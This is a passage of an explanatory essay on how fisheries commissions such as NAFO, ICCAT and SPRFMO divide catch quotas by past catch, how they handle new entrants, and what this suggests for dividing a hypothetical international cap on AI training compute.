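# Dividing fishing quotas by past catch: the dispute over new entrants and what it suggests for caps on AI compute

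## How a shared catch limit is divided, and what a compute cap would limit

Fisheries commissions, formally called regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), are treaty bodies through which states jointly manage stocks of fish, such as tuna and mackerel, that cross borders or live on the high seas. A commission usually limits the yearly catch and divides it among its members, mainly according to how much each has caught in the past. States that came to a fishery late, above all developing states with the fish in their own waters, have contested that basis for decades. A similar dispute could arise over artificial intelligence (AI) if states ever agreed to cap the total computing power used to train AI models, because they would have to decide how much of it each could use.

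### The total, the shares and who decides them

A commission that limits a fishery sets a total allowable catch (TAC), which is the most that all states together may catch from a stock in a year. It also makes an allocation, which divides that total into a share for each state. Setting the total is in principle a scientific matter, since biologists can estimate how much fishing a stock will bear, and commissions have scientific committees to advise them. They have no comparable guidance for the allocation. Cox (2009), in *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), quotes an earlier study of best practice that described the negotiation of shares as "subjective and highly politicized".

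Setting the total catch and dividing it are formally separate decisions, but they tend to merge, partly because a delegation that defends a share fixed in tonnes is also defending a total large enough to contain it. At the time of Cox's review, commissions gave their members tonnes or numbers of vessels. None explicitly gave them a percentage of the total, though two North Atlantic bodies informally kept each country's proportion steady from year to year.

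The member states take both decisions. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, for example, is open to coastal states of the area and to states whose vessels fish there for the stocks it manages, according to its founding agreement as published by the FAO (the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization). Its meetings therefore include both coastal states, which have the stock in their own waters, and distant-water states, whose fleets fish far from home.

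Most commissions decide by consensus. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus, for the council of its seabed authority, as "the absence of any formal objection", and fisheries delegates understand it in much the same way. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, or block it alone by objecting. Greenpeace (2024), which campaigns for stronger protection of the high seas, complains that consensus allows a minority to block conservation measures.

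Some treaties allow a vote when consensus fails. A protocol amending the Atlantic tuna convention, published by the UK government (2023), keeps consensus as the general rule but otherwise requires a two-thirds majority, with one vote per member. *Allocating fish across jurisdictions*, by the law professor Jon Van Dyke, describes a more elaborate system in the commission for the western and central Pacific. Some decisions there need consensus, and others need an enhanced majority among the distant-water countries and another among the island countries, so that neither group can outvote the other.

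Treaties that allow voting generally also let a member exempt itself from an adopted measure by filing a formal objection. In the Indian Ocean, a member has 120 days to object, according to GTA, TUPA and WWF's *IOTC Objections Report* (2023). The report cites a 2010 review that found this procedure weak and out of date, since newer treaties allow objections only on specific grounds. Under one of these newer treaties, in the South Pacific, a member may object only if a decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the treaty or other international law, as Guggisberg explains. The member must also adopt an equivalent measure of its own, and a review panel automatically examines the case. The Northwest Atlantic commission has reformed its procedure along similar lines, with a panel that can only make recommendations. Older commissions cannot easily do the same, because their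 voting and objection rules are in their founding treaties, which the FAO regards as difficult to amend.

The right to object matters a great deal for allocation because, under the older rules, a member that thinks its share too small can fish outside the agreement even if a majority has voted for it. No outside authority can compel the member to comply. Cox draws on game theory to argue that an agreement on shares has to be self-enforcing, which means that no state may be worse off inside it than acting alone. Even one state that believes it would do better alone has reason to defect.

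### What the treaties require

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea is the basic law on fishing at sea. Article 56 gives a coastal state sovereign rights over the fish in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and under Article 61 the state sets the allowable catch there. For highly migratory species such as tuna, Article 64 requires coastal states and other states fishing in the region to cooperate, directly or through an international organization, both inside and beyond the zones.

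On the high seas, by contrast, Article 116 of the Convention recognizes that all states have the right for their nationals to fish, subject to their treaty obligations and to the rights and interests of coastal states. Articles 117 and 118 also require states to restrain their own nationals and to negotiate with other states that exploit the same resources. Under Article 119, states must base catch limits on the best scientific evidence available to them, and their measures must not discriminate against the fishermen of any state.

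These articles support two claims that are hard to reconcile, and neither determines how many tonnes a state may catch. A coastal state can base its claim on the fish in its zone, where a commission cannot override its rights without its consent. A flag state, the state in which a fishing vessel is registered, can base its claim on the freedom to fish on the high seas. *Fact of fiction?*, a paper by Haas, Goodman and colleagues on the vocabulary of allocation talks, points out that this freedom belongs equally to a state that has fished a stock for decades and to one that has never fished it.

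A second treaty, the United Nations' *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, filled part of the gap for stocks that migrate or straddle the edge of a zone. It made the commissions the main way for states to cooperate. Under Article 8, only states that join a commission, or agree to apply its rules, have access to the fish those rules cover. States with a "real interest" in a fishery, which the Agreement does not define, may join. Article 10 requires members to agree, "as appropriate", on shares of the catch or of fishing effort, and on how to accommodate the fishing interests of new members.

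Article 11 deals with new members directly. In deciding what rights a newcomer should have, states must take into account, among other things:

- the state of the stock and the existing level of fishing;
- the interests, fishing patterns and practices of new and existing members;
- what each has contributed to conservation, data and research;
- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on the stock;
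- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on marine life;
- the interests of developing states of the region in whose waters the stock also occurs.

The list does not clearly settle even whether members may close a fully used fishery to all newcomers. Its items also conflict, since existing levels of fishing favour states already in the fishery, while the last two items favour states that may have caught very little.

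Article 24 requires members to avoid placing a "disproportionate burden" of conservation on developing states, and Article 25 requires members to help these states take part in high-seas fisheries, including by easing their access, subject to Article 11. Interpretations differ on how much fish this gives them. Van Dyke reads the provisions as giving developing states of the region a stronger right to enter than rich states from outside it. Cox, following the same best-practice study, notes that nothing in the Agreement gives a developing state even a presumptive right to an allocation on the high seas. Both can be correct, since a state could have a preference of unspecified size and still receive no quota. Haas and colleagues observe that the Agreement also provides no criteria for recognizing a disproportionate burden.

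The law lists factors to consider without setting their relative weights, and the commissions that wrote their own lists have mostly left out weights too. The Pacific tuna treaty lists ten factors, from historic catch to the aspirations of small island states, but gives no guidance on their relative importance. The Atlantic tuna commission drew up a longer list in 2001 after extensive consultation, but its members never agreed on weights and have used the criteria as a loose guide. In Cox's judgment, without explicit and quantitative criteria, states fall back on historical catch, whatever else the list contains. Haas and colleagues add that each delegation argues from the criteria that suit it best.

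### The case for past catch and the case against it

Catch history is a state's record of past catches, used to claim a share. To turn it into a number, negotiators have to choose a reference period, the years whose catches count. Giving out rights in proportion to past use is called grandfathering. Cox finds that governments have also used it for water rights and in greenhouse gas policy, where 1990 emissions were the starting point for national targets.

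The first attraction of past catch as a basis for quotas is that it can be measured. Catches leave records, and delegations that agree on little else can agree on how to add them up. A developing state's aspirations or a coastal village's need cannot be added up in a comparable way. Still, the measurement is less objective than it looks, because states can dispute both the choice of years and catch attribution, the rule that decides whether fish taken by a foreign vessel in a coastal state's waters count for the flag state or the coastal state.

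Dividing quotas by past catch also protects investment. Owners bought vessels and processing plants, and crews took up the trade, because they expected the fishing to continue. The treaties give some recognition to this interest. Under Article 62 of the Convention, coastal states that admit foreign fleets to their zones must consider the need to minimize economic dislocation in states whose nationals have habitually fished there. The Atlantic tuna criteria are meant to be applied gradually for a similar reason.

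Another argument for grandfathering is that it helps win the consent of the states with the largest catches. Their restraint does most for the stock, and they can block a decision or object to it. Cox invokes the endowment effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people value what they already hold above an uncertain gain of equal or even greater expected worth. Governments also have to negotiate with their own fishing industries, not only with other governments, and an industry that has a quota will fight to keep it. The need for consent is probably the best explanation of why grandfathering persists, but it is weaker as a justification, since it shows only that incumbents can refuse other rules.

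Haas and colleagues note that some states built their fleets with public subsidies, so allocating quotas by catch history rewards past subsidies with future fishing. States that lacked the capital to build a fleet have a short catch record or none, even if much of the stock lives in their waters, and the rule makes that disadvantage permanent. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 24, because a state that never contributed to overfishing may have to give up the growth of its fishery to repair the damage.

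Another objection is that dividing quota by past catch can encourage states to fish more just before a limit takes effect, since a larger catch during the reference period earns a larger share. Cox reports that prospective members have delayed joining commissions until they had built up enough capacity to claim the share they thought fair. Using a reference period that has already ended removes this incentive if everyone believes the period won't change, but it also shuts out states that weren't fishing then.

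Finally, shares may not last if many members regard them as unfair. Cox, as well as Haas and colleagues, cites the 2007 best-practice study, which linked perceived inequity in allocation to non-compliance and instability in the commissions. This counts against the argument from consent, or at least limits it. Grandfathering secures the agreement of those who already have a catch but risks losing those who do not. Which group matters more depends on how much the second could catch outside the agreement.

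### A worked example

Suppose that three invented states fish a stock with a total catch limit of 100,000 tonnes. Arden is a distant-water state with a long record. Belmar is another, with a smaller fleet that has been growing. Corin is a developing coastal state that has only recently acquired vessels. Under a pure catch-history rule, each state's quota is the limit multiplied by its own average catch in the reference period and divided by the average catch of all three:

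quota = limit × (own catch ÷ total catch)

A half-history, half-equal rule applies that formula to 50,000 tonnes and splits the other 50,000 into three equal parts of 16,667 tonnes. The table shows the results of both rules for an early and a late reference period.

| Tonnes a year | Arden | Belmar | Corin | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average catch, early period | 84,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
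| Average catch, late period | 75,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Quota by early history | 70,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Quota by late history | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Quota, half early history, half equal | 51,667 | 29,167 | 19,167 | 100,000 (rounded) |
| Quota, half late history, half equal | 41,667 | 31,667 | 26,667 | 100,000 (rounded) |

Moving the reference period from early to late years, under the same rule, raises Corin's quota from 5,000 tonnes to 20,000. Belmar gains 5,000 tonnes and Arden loses 20,000. The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of principle. Dividing half the catch limit equally and half by early catches gives every state a quota within 2,000 tonnes of what it would get from late catches alone. A delegation that loses the argument for dividing half equally may still gain most of the same tonnage by negotiating later reference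 years in a technical session.

The three states were recently catching 150,000 tonnes, so the limit requires them to give up a third of their combined catch. If the limit is divided by late catch history, each state gives up a third of its recent catch. If it is divided by early history, Arden gives up 7 per cent and Corin 83 per cent, which Corin could plausibly call a disproportionate burden. If half is divided equally and half by late history, Arden gives up 44 per cent and Corin 11 per cent. Arden is also the state whose objection would do the most harm to the stock.

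If each state insisted on the rule that suits it best, their claims would total about 128,000 tonnes. The members could satisfy every claim only by raising the limit.

The example also shows why states have an incentive to build a catch record. If Corin had caught 40,000 tonnes a year in the late period instead of 30,000, while the others' catches stayed the same, its share by late history would have risen from 20 to 25 per cent, giving it another 5,000 tonnes a year for as long as the allocation lasted. A new entrant is a state that seeks a share after others have established theirs. A fourth state with no past catches would receive nothing under pure history. Under either half-equal rule it would receive 12,500 tonnes, and each of the original three would lose about 4,167.

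### What a cap on compute would limit

In AI, "compute" can mean the hardware (chips and the data centres that house them) or the amount of calculation it performs. Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed. People write the totals for large training runs as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

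There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release. Using a finished model also takes compute, and for a popular model this can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A fisheries commission would face a comparable problem if it counted only some kinds of landing.

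A per-run threshold sets a compute level for any single training run, and the level is the same for every state. The thresholds that governments have written into law so far don't prohibit runs above that level. In the AI Act, and in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, exceeding the threshold triggers duties such as reporting and evaluation. The article on compute thresholds recommends using them to select runs for closer scrutiny. A stricter version could forbid larger runs. Neither version requires dividing a total among states. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a state with one developer and a state with fifty face the same rule, and one state's runs don't reduce another's allowance. Total compute remains unlimited, since any number of runs can take place below the threshold.

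An aggregate compute ceiling, which a treaty might one day set, would instead limit the compute that all states together may use or own. A ceiling on use might be 10^28 FLOP of training in a year, enough for a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP. Each run in one country would leave less compute for the others. A ceiling on ownership would limit the number of chips, much as some fisheries commissions limit vessels rather than catch.

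Like a shared catch limit, an aggregate ceiling on compute would have to be divided among the parties before any government could know how much it was allowed to use. States that already used the most compute would have reason to ask for shares in proportion to past use, and states that had come late to AI would have reason to refuse.

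## New members in the Northwest Atlantic and Atlantic tuna commissions

States that wanted to start fishing in the Atlantic in the 1990s found that others had already divided most of the valuable stocks. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages flatfish, redfish, shrimp and other species on the high seas off eastern Canada, told prospective members in 1999 to expect very little. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which covers the whole Atlantic and the Mediterranean, drew up criteria in 2001 that gave latecomers grounds for claiming a share. Latecomers have since won some quota there, but slowly, and their clearest recent gains came when the total quota was rising.

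### NAFO's warning to future members

When NAFO's members reviewed their quotas in the late 1990s, the sharing system was already about twenty years old. A table gave certain members a quota in each stock. The remainder, listed under "Others", belonged to no single member, so a state without its own quota could fish from it. The founding convention also contained a clause favouring coastal communities that depended on the fishery. France invoked it for Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, its islands off Newfoundland. Canada replied that the clause referred to "the Contracting Party" in the singular and recognized Canada's contributions. NAFO's *Report of the Working Group on Allocation of Fishing Rights* (1999) records the exchange, which took place at a meeting in Halifax that April.

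The United States joined in 1995, long after the other members had settled how to divide the quotas. In March 1998 it proposed a three-step allocation method that put coastal states first, which would have helped the United States. Japan rejected the idea, saying that no international agreement gives coastal states such priority. In Halifax the head of the US delegation asked for an allocation process that was "clear and transparent" and that recognized the legitimate needs of all members. Besides the "Others" quota, the main opening for a member without a catch record was an allowance of 100 fishing days for shrimp on the Flemish Cap, a bank east of Newfoundland. Canada regarded the quota and the allowance as serving the same purpose.

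Delegates looked for unused quota that could be reallocated. Japan complained that some members caught very little of their large quotas while others could have used the fish. It was willing to consider one part of the US plan. If a member used less than about 60 to 70 per cent of its quota for three years running, its quota would be cut to its average catch, and NAFO would redistribute the difference. Canada doubted that such a "use it or lose it" rule was fair without a close look at why the quotas went unused. The rule would also have given a member with unused quota a reason to fish it. The chairman listed possible criteria for future allocations but did not weight them or judge their importance.

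The members found it easier to agree about states that had not yet joined. A US working paper considered the factors in Article 11 of the Fish Stocks Agreement and concluded that future members "cannot make strong claims" for the foreseeable future. According to the paper, every relevant coastal state and every state with a significant fishing history in the area already belonged. The remaining potential members were states with no record of fishing there and states whose vessels had fished the area without belonging to the organization.

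The US paper had suggested making room for newcomers by looking for margins in the quota table and by sharing more broadly once depleted stocks recovered. Several members objected that only existing members should benefit from the recovery, in recognition of their restraint. At the chairman's request, the United States then drafted a resolution that mentioned only new fisheries and the "Others" quota.

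NAFO's General Council, in which all members sit, adopted the *Resolution to Guide the Expectations of Future New Members* on 17 September 1999, according to NAFO's list of its measures. The resolution confirms that any state may join, but warns that "presently and for the foreseeable future, stocks managed by NAFO are fully allocated". It says opportunities for new members are "likely to be limited, for instance," to stocks without a quota or effort limit and to the "Others" category. The resolution is guidance and does not forbid members from giving a newcomer more.

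In practice, "fully allocated" included the many NAFO stocks then in such poor condition that nobody was allowed to target them. The members had therefore already divided the fish that any recovery would bring, and the resolution offered no share of them to a state that joined while the stocks were low. A newcomer would also have had difficulty getting a vote on the matter. The convention then gave seats on the Fisheries Commission, which dealt with quotas, only to members that were fishing in the area or could show that they expected to do so by the following year.

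Though a recent and dissatisfied member itself, the United States had reason to draft this text, because it already had a seat and any state that joined later would compete with it for the same "Others" quota. It did obtain some access over time. NOAA's *International Affairs; U.S. Fishing Opportunities in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization*, a notice from the US fisheries agency, announced what American vessels could fish for there in 2019.

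South Korea, another member that had joined in the 1990s, made a formal statement about quota allocation at the same 1999 annual meeting. In *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now* (2011), Andrew Serdy, a law professor at Southampton and former Australian diplomat, describes Korea's experience as a new entrant to NAFO as bruising. He thinks this may explain why Korea later stayed out of the treaty on southern bluefin tuna until it had negotiated an acceptable quota. If so, Korea learned to bargain before joining. A warning like NAFO's may therefore lead other states to do the same, and they can keep fishing outside the rules during the talks.

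### The Atlantic tuna criteria of 2001 and 2015

Many of ICCAT's latecomers had tuna in their own waters, so the commission could not treat them as distant outsiders. In 2000 its chairman wrote to many non-members under the commission's rules on bluefin tuna, swordfish and unregulated catches. The recipients included Argentina, Barbados, Belize, Grenada, Liberia and Norway. Serdy points out that most of the recipients had an Atlantic coast.

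Developing coastal states were meanwhile pressing for change from inside the commission. Namibia submitted a statement on their behalf in 1997. In 1998 Brazil submitted one on the concerns of coastal states and developing nations that treated a state's share of past catches as its "quantitative responsibility" for endangering the stock. On that view, a long catch record is a reason to give a state a smaller quota. In 1999 South Africa contested the division of South Atlantic swordfish, and ICCAT set up a working group on allocation criteria, which met four times in Madrid, Brussels and Murcia before finishing in November 2001. Morocco and Cape Verde also took part in the dispute. Japan and the European Community, both with large established fleets, were on the other side.

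Some claims came from states that had fished before and stopped. Norway told ICCAT in 1998 that it had developed tuna fisheries in the 1950s and had given them up in 1986, when the fish no longer migrated into its waters. The stock had since reappeared nearby. A reference period drawn from the 1990s would have treated Norway as a newcomer to a fishery it had worked for three decades. Serdy also objects that such rules give states a reason to keep fishing even when the stock needs to recover, because they lose their claim if they stop.

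The *ICCAT Criteria for the Allocation of Fishing Possibilities*, which the group agreed in 2001, first set conditions for receiving any quota at all. A state has to be a member or a formally cooperating non-member, and it must be able to apply ICCAT's rules and supply accurate data. Fifteen criteria follow, in four groups:

- past and present fishing, which includes historical catches and each state's fishing patterns;
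- the condition of the stock and where it lives, including how much of it is in national waters;
- the circumstances of each state, such as small-scale fishers, dependent coastal communities, the economies of developing states, food security, jobs, the interests of fleets that have habitually fished there, and the right to fish on the high seas;
- each state's record of compliance, control of its vessels, data collection and research.

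Historical catch is only one of fifteen criteria, which are neither ranked nor weighted, and the panels that negotiate quotas for each stock decide how gradually to apply them. The list also had modest legal standing. Serdy notes that the full commission apparently saw no need to endorse it formally because the working group had reached consensus. ICCAT revised the criteria in 2015, still without weights, and adopted the revision as a resolution, which does not bind its members.

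The criteria probably changed what states argued about more than how quotas were calculated. Before 2001, a state without catches had to persuade the others that its coastline or its poverty was relevant. Afterwards, members accepted that these factors were relevant and argued over how many tonnes they justified, on which the criteria give no guidance.

### Bluefin tuna shares before and after the 2025 agreement

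In November 2025 ICCAT agreed on quotas for eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin tuna for 2026 to 2028 "after extended discussions" (ICCAT, 2025). Europêche, the association of fishing companies in the European Union (EU), reported that the commission had let in four new entrants: Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal. Namibia gained its place 28 years after its statement on coastal developing states.

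The new total was 48,403 tonnes, an increase of 19.3 per cent according to The Fisherman's *U.S. Gets Small Bluefin Increase For ’26 While Europe Goes All In*, so the old total was about 40,570 tonnes. Agence Europe's *ICCAT increases bluefin tuna catch quotas for EU fleet by 16%* (2025) reports that the EU's quota rose from 21,503 to 25,164 tonnes. The EU's share of the total therefore fell from about 53 per cent to about 52 per cent.

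| Eastern bluefin tuna | 2025 | From 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, tonnes | about 40,570 | 48,403 | +19.3% |
| EU quota, tonnes | 21,503 | 25,164 | +17.0% |
| Left for everyone else, tonnes | about 19,070 | 23,239 | +21.9% |
| EU share of the total | 53.0% | 52.0% | −1.0 point |

If the EU had kept its old percentage, it would have received about 490 tonnes more, though its quota still grew by more than 3,600 tonnes. Javier Garat, then president of the industry group Europêche, complained in remarks carried by FiskerForum that the EU had reduced its share to accommodate new claims and had set "a worrying precedent". He singled out Senegal's quota, citing the country's problems that year in managing its tropical tuna quotas. Either side could have cited the criteria, which include both a state's compliance record and whether it is a developing coastal state, as Senegal is.

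The comparison cannot show that the criteria caused the shift. They had existed for 24 years by then, and the growth of the stock is a simpler explanation for the timing. According to Europêche, the new total was the highest that ICCAT's scientists had recommended, because the stock was in good condition. The increase allowed the commission to give quota to four newcomers without reducing the EU's existing tonnage. National Fisherman's *US secures record bluefin tuna quota increase* reported that the deal needed the approval of all 55 members, so avoiding such a cut mattered. Even after 24 years with the criteria in place, one long-established member still held more than half of the quota, and admitting the four states changed its share by only one percentage point.

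### Bigeye and yellowfin tuna, 2018 to 2026

Bigeye tuna, prized for sashimi, is an example of what happens when the total catch has to fall. In October 2018 ICCAT's scientists found the Atlantic stock significantly overfished. Saving Seafood reported that ending the overfishing would require cutting the allowed catch by about 40 per cent. The commission met for eight days in Dubrovnik the next month but failed to reach a comprehensive agreement. A cut that large could not take effect until members decided who would bear it. Developing coastal states did not want to stop expanding their catch to repair damage they attributed mainly to others, and countries with large fleets did not want to make the cuts alone.

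ICCAT kept a total catch limit on the stock each year. It extended the existing limit of 65,000 tonnes into 2019. At the end of 2019 it set limits of 62,500 tonnes for 2020 and 61,500 for 2021, with interim national limits that cut the largest fleets by a higher percentage than smaller ones. It set 62,000 tonnes for 2022. Members did not agree on shares at the 2022 or 2023 meetings, and each time they extended that limit for another year.

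In 2018 the dispute over shares helped keep the total catch limit too high, because scientists wanted a much deeper cut than the members could agree how to divide. By 2022 the outlook for the stock had improved, and the lack of a deal delayed an increase that many members wanted. Delaying an increase does less harm to the fish than delaying a cut, but it holds back the extra tonnage that a commission could most easily give to latecomers.

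The members reached a settlement in Limassol, Cyprus, in November 2024, after five years of discussions, according to Agence Europe's *ICCAT ratifies management measures for tropical tuna stocks*. They agreed on shares at the same meeting at which they raised the total by 18 per cent, or about 11,000 tonnes, to 73,011 tonnes. The new total included 6,100 tonnes for small-scale fishers. Past catch still matters under the arrangement, which sorts members partly by whether their average catch over a reference period exceeded a threshold.

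In 2025 the members concentrated on bluefin. They returned to bigeye in November 2026 at a meeting in Vilamoura, Portugal. *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (Ruta Pesquera, 2026) lists bigeye among the meeting's central subjects. Belize received a larger bigeye allocation, according to *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement* (Mattu, 2026). Belize was one of the states ICCAT's chairman wrote to in 2000. It joined the commission in 2005, about two decades before it received the larger allocation.

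For Atlantic yellowfin tuna, by contrast, ICCAT sets a total catch limit but has never divided it among states. The limit stayed at 110,000 tonnes in 2024. Members made no progress on shares at the 2025 meeting and failed again to agree in 2026. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that the catch had by then exceeded the limit for 12 years. ICCAT's scientific committee has repeatedly asked for an allocation scheme to stop the overshoot. It reasons that without national quotas, no state can exceed its own, so the commission cannot hold any state to account when the combined catch is too large.

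The positions at a panel meeting in May 2026 suggest why the talks are stuck. ICCAT (2026) recorded that Senegal was deeply concerned about the excess catches and wanted shares based on each member's current catches and dependence on the species, with due consideration for developing coastal states. A rule based on current catches would favour states whose fleets have recently grown and reward catches made while the total was being exceeded. The United Kingdom proposed a framework modelled on the bigeye arrangement, with a reference period and a catch threshold.

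Europêche blamed procedure for the failure in November. Xavier Leduc, by then its president, said that several members, including the EU, had been willing to find a solution, but that no common text had circulated until the eve of the final day. Europêche represents fleets with a long catch record, so its account of who was willing deserves some caution. Its warning about timing is harder to dismiss, because scientists will assess the stock again in 2027. If they recommend a lower total catch, the members will have to agree on how to share the cut, which they failed to do for bigeye in 2018.

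### Whether a commission may close a fishery

NAFO and ICCAT both assume that existing members may decide what a newcomer gets. The legal basis for this is weaker than the practice suggests. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, so a state outside a commission keeps its freedom to fish on the high seas. In Serdy's view, this also discourages members from restraining themselves, since outsiders may take the fish they leave. For example, anecdotal reports from the early years of the southern bluefin dispute describe Taiwanese vessels moving onto grounds that Japanese vessels had left after filling their quota.

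Serdy accepts that international fisheries now need rules to limit entry. The Fish Stocks Agreement comes close to providing them through the access rule in Article 8 and through Article 17, which forbids states to fish the stocks a commission manages unless they join it or apply its rules. But the Agreement binds only its parties. Its rules could bind other states as customary law if states generally accepted them as law, and Serdy argues that the commissions are hindering this by taking a self-serving view of what cooperation requires of newcomers.

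A state that wanted to become a cooperating non-member of the southern bluefin commission, for example, had to promise in writing each year to abide by all the commission's decisions. If those decisions include a quota table that omits the applicant, the applicant has promised not to fish. The US working paper of 1999 similarly argued that, because NAFO divided all the allowable catch among its members, a state outside NAFO might find it impossible to apply the rules and still fish. A newcomer that cooperates on these terms may have to give up its whole catch, whereas an existing member that cooperates gives up only part.

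States with a "real interest" are entitled to join, and the Fish Stocks Agreement forbids terms of participation that discriminate against them. NAFO's working group tried to define the phrase and failed. Japan took it to mean a sincere intention to fish, the capacity to do so and a clear record of fishing in the area, a test no true newcomer could pass. Canada, Denmark and Norway thought the phrase concerned only the right to join, not quotas. An attempt to define it in the treaty for the South East Atlantic also failed.

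A narrow definition of "real interest" could backfire. Serdy cites a warning by the legal scholar Erik Jaap Molenaar that if a commission bars a state for lacking such an interest, it cannot easily hold that state to the duty to refrain from fishing. The members also would not be justified in boarding the state's vessels or taking other steps to deter them. Refusing membership may therefore leave a state freer to fish than admitting it would. This makes NAFO's formula look shrewd. The organization declared itself open to all and its stocks fully allocated, which kept the fish for existing members without a refusal that a newcomer could challenge.

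Serdy argues that the modern case for excluding new entrants resembles the abstention doctrine of the 1950s. Under that doctrine, states that had studied, managed and fully used a stock could ask others to stay away from it. The United States promoted the doctrine, and a 1952 treaty with Japan and Canada put it into practice in the North Pacific. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda objected that this was close to acquiring property by long use, and contrary to the freedom of the high seas. The doctrine was later discredited, but it did require the states that claimed a stock to keep it productive. Serdy complains that today's members want to exclude others but are collectively unwilling to restore depleted stocks to the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, even though current law also requires this.

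Serdy also argues that closing a fishery is unfair. Closure may prevent overfishing, but it benefits the states that caused the problem at the expense of those that did not. He calls this "fundamentally illegitimate", as quoted in the University of Southampton's *SMMI professor publishes book on international fisheries law* (2016).

NAFO's members could reply that they had accepted closures and low quotas, and that a state arriving after the recovery would profit from sacrifices it had not made. Both claims can be true of the same members, who first depleted a stock and then gave up catches to rebuild it. Serdy's argument is strongest for a state with no record in the fishery, and offers little support to one whose vessels had fished the stock from outside the rules. According to the US paper, NAFO's future applicants were likely to come from both groups.

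Compensating excluded newcomers is an obvious middle course if members may not simply shut them out and cannot admit everyone without ruining the stock. In *The New Entrants Problem in International Fisheries Law*, Serdy asks whether the winners from closure should compensate the losers, and how. He looks for remedies more in legal policy than in existing law. One is compulsory dispute settlement, which would give both sides a reason to moderate their claims because an outside tribunal might examine them. The other is to let states trade quotas more widely. A newcomer could then buy quota, and a member with too many vessels would be paid for giving up catch instead of losing it in a negotiation.

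Trading quota would let newcomers enter without raising the total. It would not by itself answer the fairness objection, because newcomers would have to pay the states that had earned quota through past fishing, and a poor coastal state might not be able to pay. Newcomers would receive compensation only if they were given some quota at the start, which they could then fish or sell. ICCAT's 2001 criteria ruled this out by prohibiting states from trading or selling any part of their quota.

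## South Pacific jack mackerel: fishing to build a catch record

States that came late to the Atlantic fisheries found the quotas already divided, but no commission managed jack mackerel on the high seas of the South Pacific until 2012. A state that expected one could still build a catch record and use it to claim a share of the quota. Jack mackerel is an oily schooling fish that is a staple food in Africa and is used in feed for farmed salmon. It lives off Chile and Peru and about halfway out to New Zealand. Governments began negotiating the treaty for the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) in 2006, and the stock collapsed before the treaty took effect in 2012.

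### Voluntary limits, 2007 to 2012

The participants tried to restrain fishing while they negotiated. Their first interim measures, in 2007, asked each state to verify which of its vessels were in the area and to share data, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). In 2009 scientists advised that fishing had probably exceeded sustainable levels since at least 2002. The participants then promised that from 2010 they would catch no more than they had recorded in 2007, 2008 or 2009. If each state picked its best year, their combined allowance could exceed the total catch in any of the three.

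By the end of 2010 the stock had shrunk by an estimated 65 per cent since 2006, to 11 per cent of its unfished size. In January 2011 the participants agreed to limit that year's catches to 60 per cent of what each had caught in 2010. Cuba, the Faroe Islands, South Korea and Venezuela refused, and China later offered a cut of 30 per cent instead of 40. A year later the participants unanimously agreed to limit 2012 catches to 40 per cent of 2010 catches. Under both rules, a state that had caught more in 2010 could catch more afterwards.

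### Why the fleets came

The Center for Public Integrity's January 2012 investigation, *Free for all decimates fish stocks in the southern Pacific*, reports that the negotiators decided at the outset to base future quotas on the tonnage of the vessels each state deployed from 2007 to 2009. Fleets from Asia, Europe and Latin America hurried south to establish claims to a quota. SPRFMO counted 75 vessels in the region by 2010. Gerard van Balsfoort, the president of a Dutch-based association of trawler companies, confirmed that this was a motive. He said that the region was one of the few that still had free entry, and that for anyone who decided too late, "they could have closed the gate".

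The negotiators had not committed to that formula. The interim measures included a disclaimer of any effect on future shares, and the commission eventually based quotas on catches in 2010. It used vessel tonnage from 2007 to 2009 only for a separate limit on the size of each state's fleet. But almost any rule based on past fishing would favour a fleet that was already there, so a company did not need to know the formula in advance.

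Open access would have drawn some of these vessels even if nobody had expected quotas. The world had far more fishing capacity than it needed, and subsidies helped fleets travel. A report for Greenpeace put the fuel tax exemptions of van Balsfoort's association at between €20.9 million and €78.2 million from 2006 to 2011. Selling the catch also brought in money. China Fishery Group, whose parent company was the leading commercial operator in the region, raised its revenue by 27 per cent in 2011 and attributed the increase to its South Pacific fleet and its Peruvian fishmeal business. A single voyage could produce both fish to sell and a catch record, so the two motives cannot be cleanly separated using catch figures.

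The wish to build a catch record probably explains the timing of the distant-water fleets' arrival better than it explains the collapse of the stock. Chile landed 72 per cent of all South Pacific jack mackerel from 2000 to 2010, and its place in the fishery was never in doubt. Its authorities approved a quota of 1.4 million tonnes for 2009, almost twice what the national research institute had advised. Fishing was also already too heavy at least four years before the talks began.

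The European Union's catches show how brief the rush was. Its vessels took more than 111,000 tonnes in 2009, about 40 per cent less in 2010 and only 2,261 tonnes in 2011. The voluntary limit for 2011 would have allowed them about 40,000 tonnes, so it did not cause the drop. The most likely reason is that fish had become scarce. The fleet also had less to gain by staying, because the participants had by then begun to use 2010 as their base year.

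### Quotas from a single year's catch

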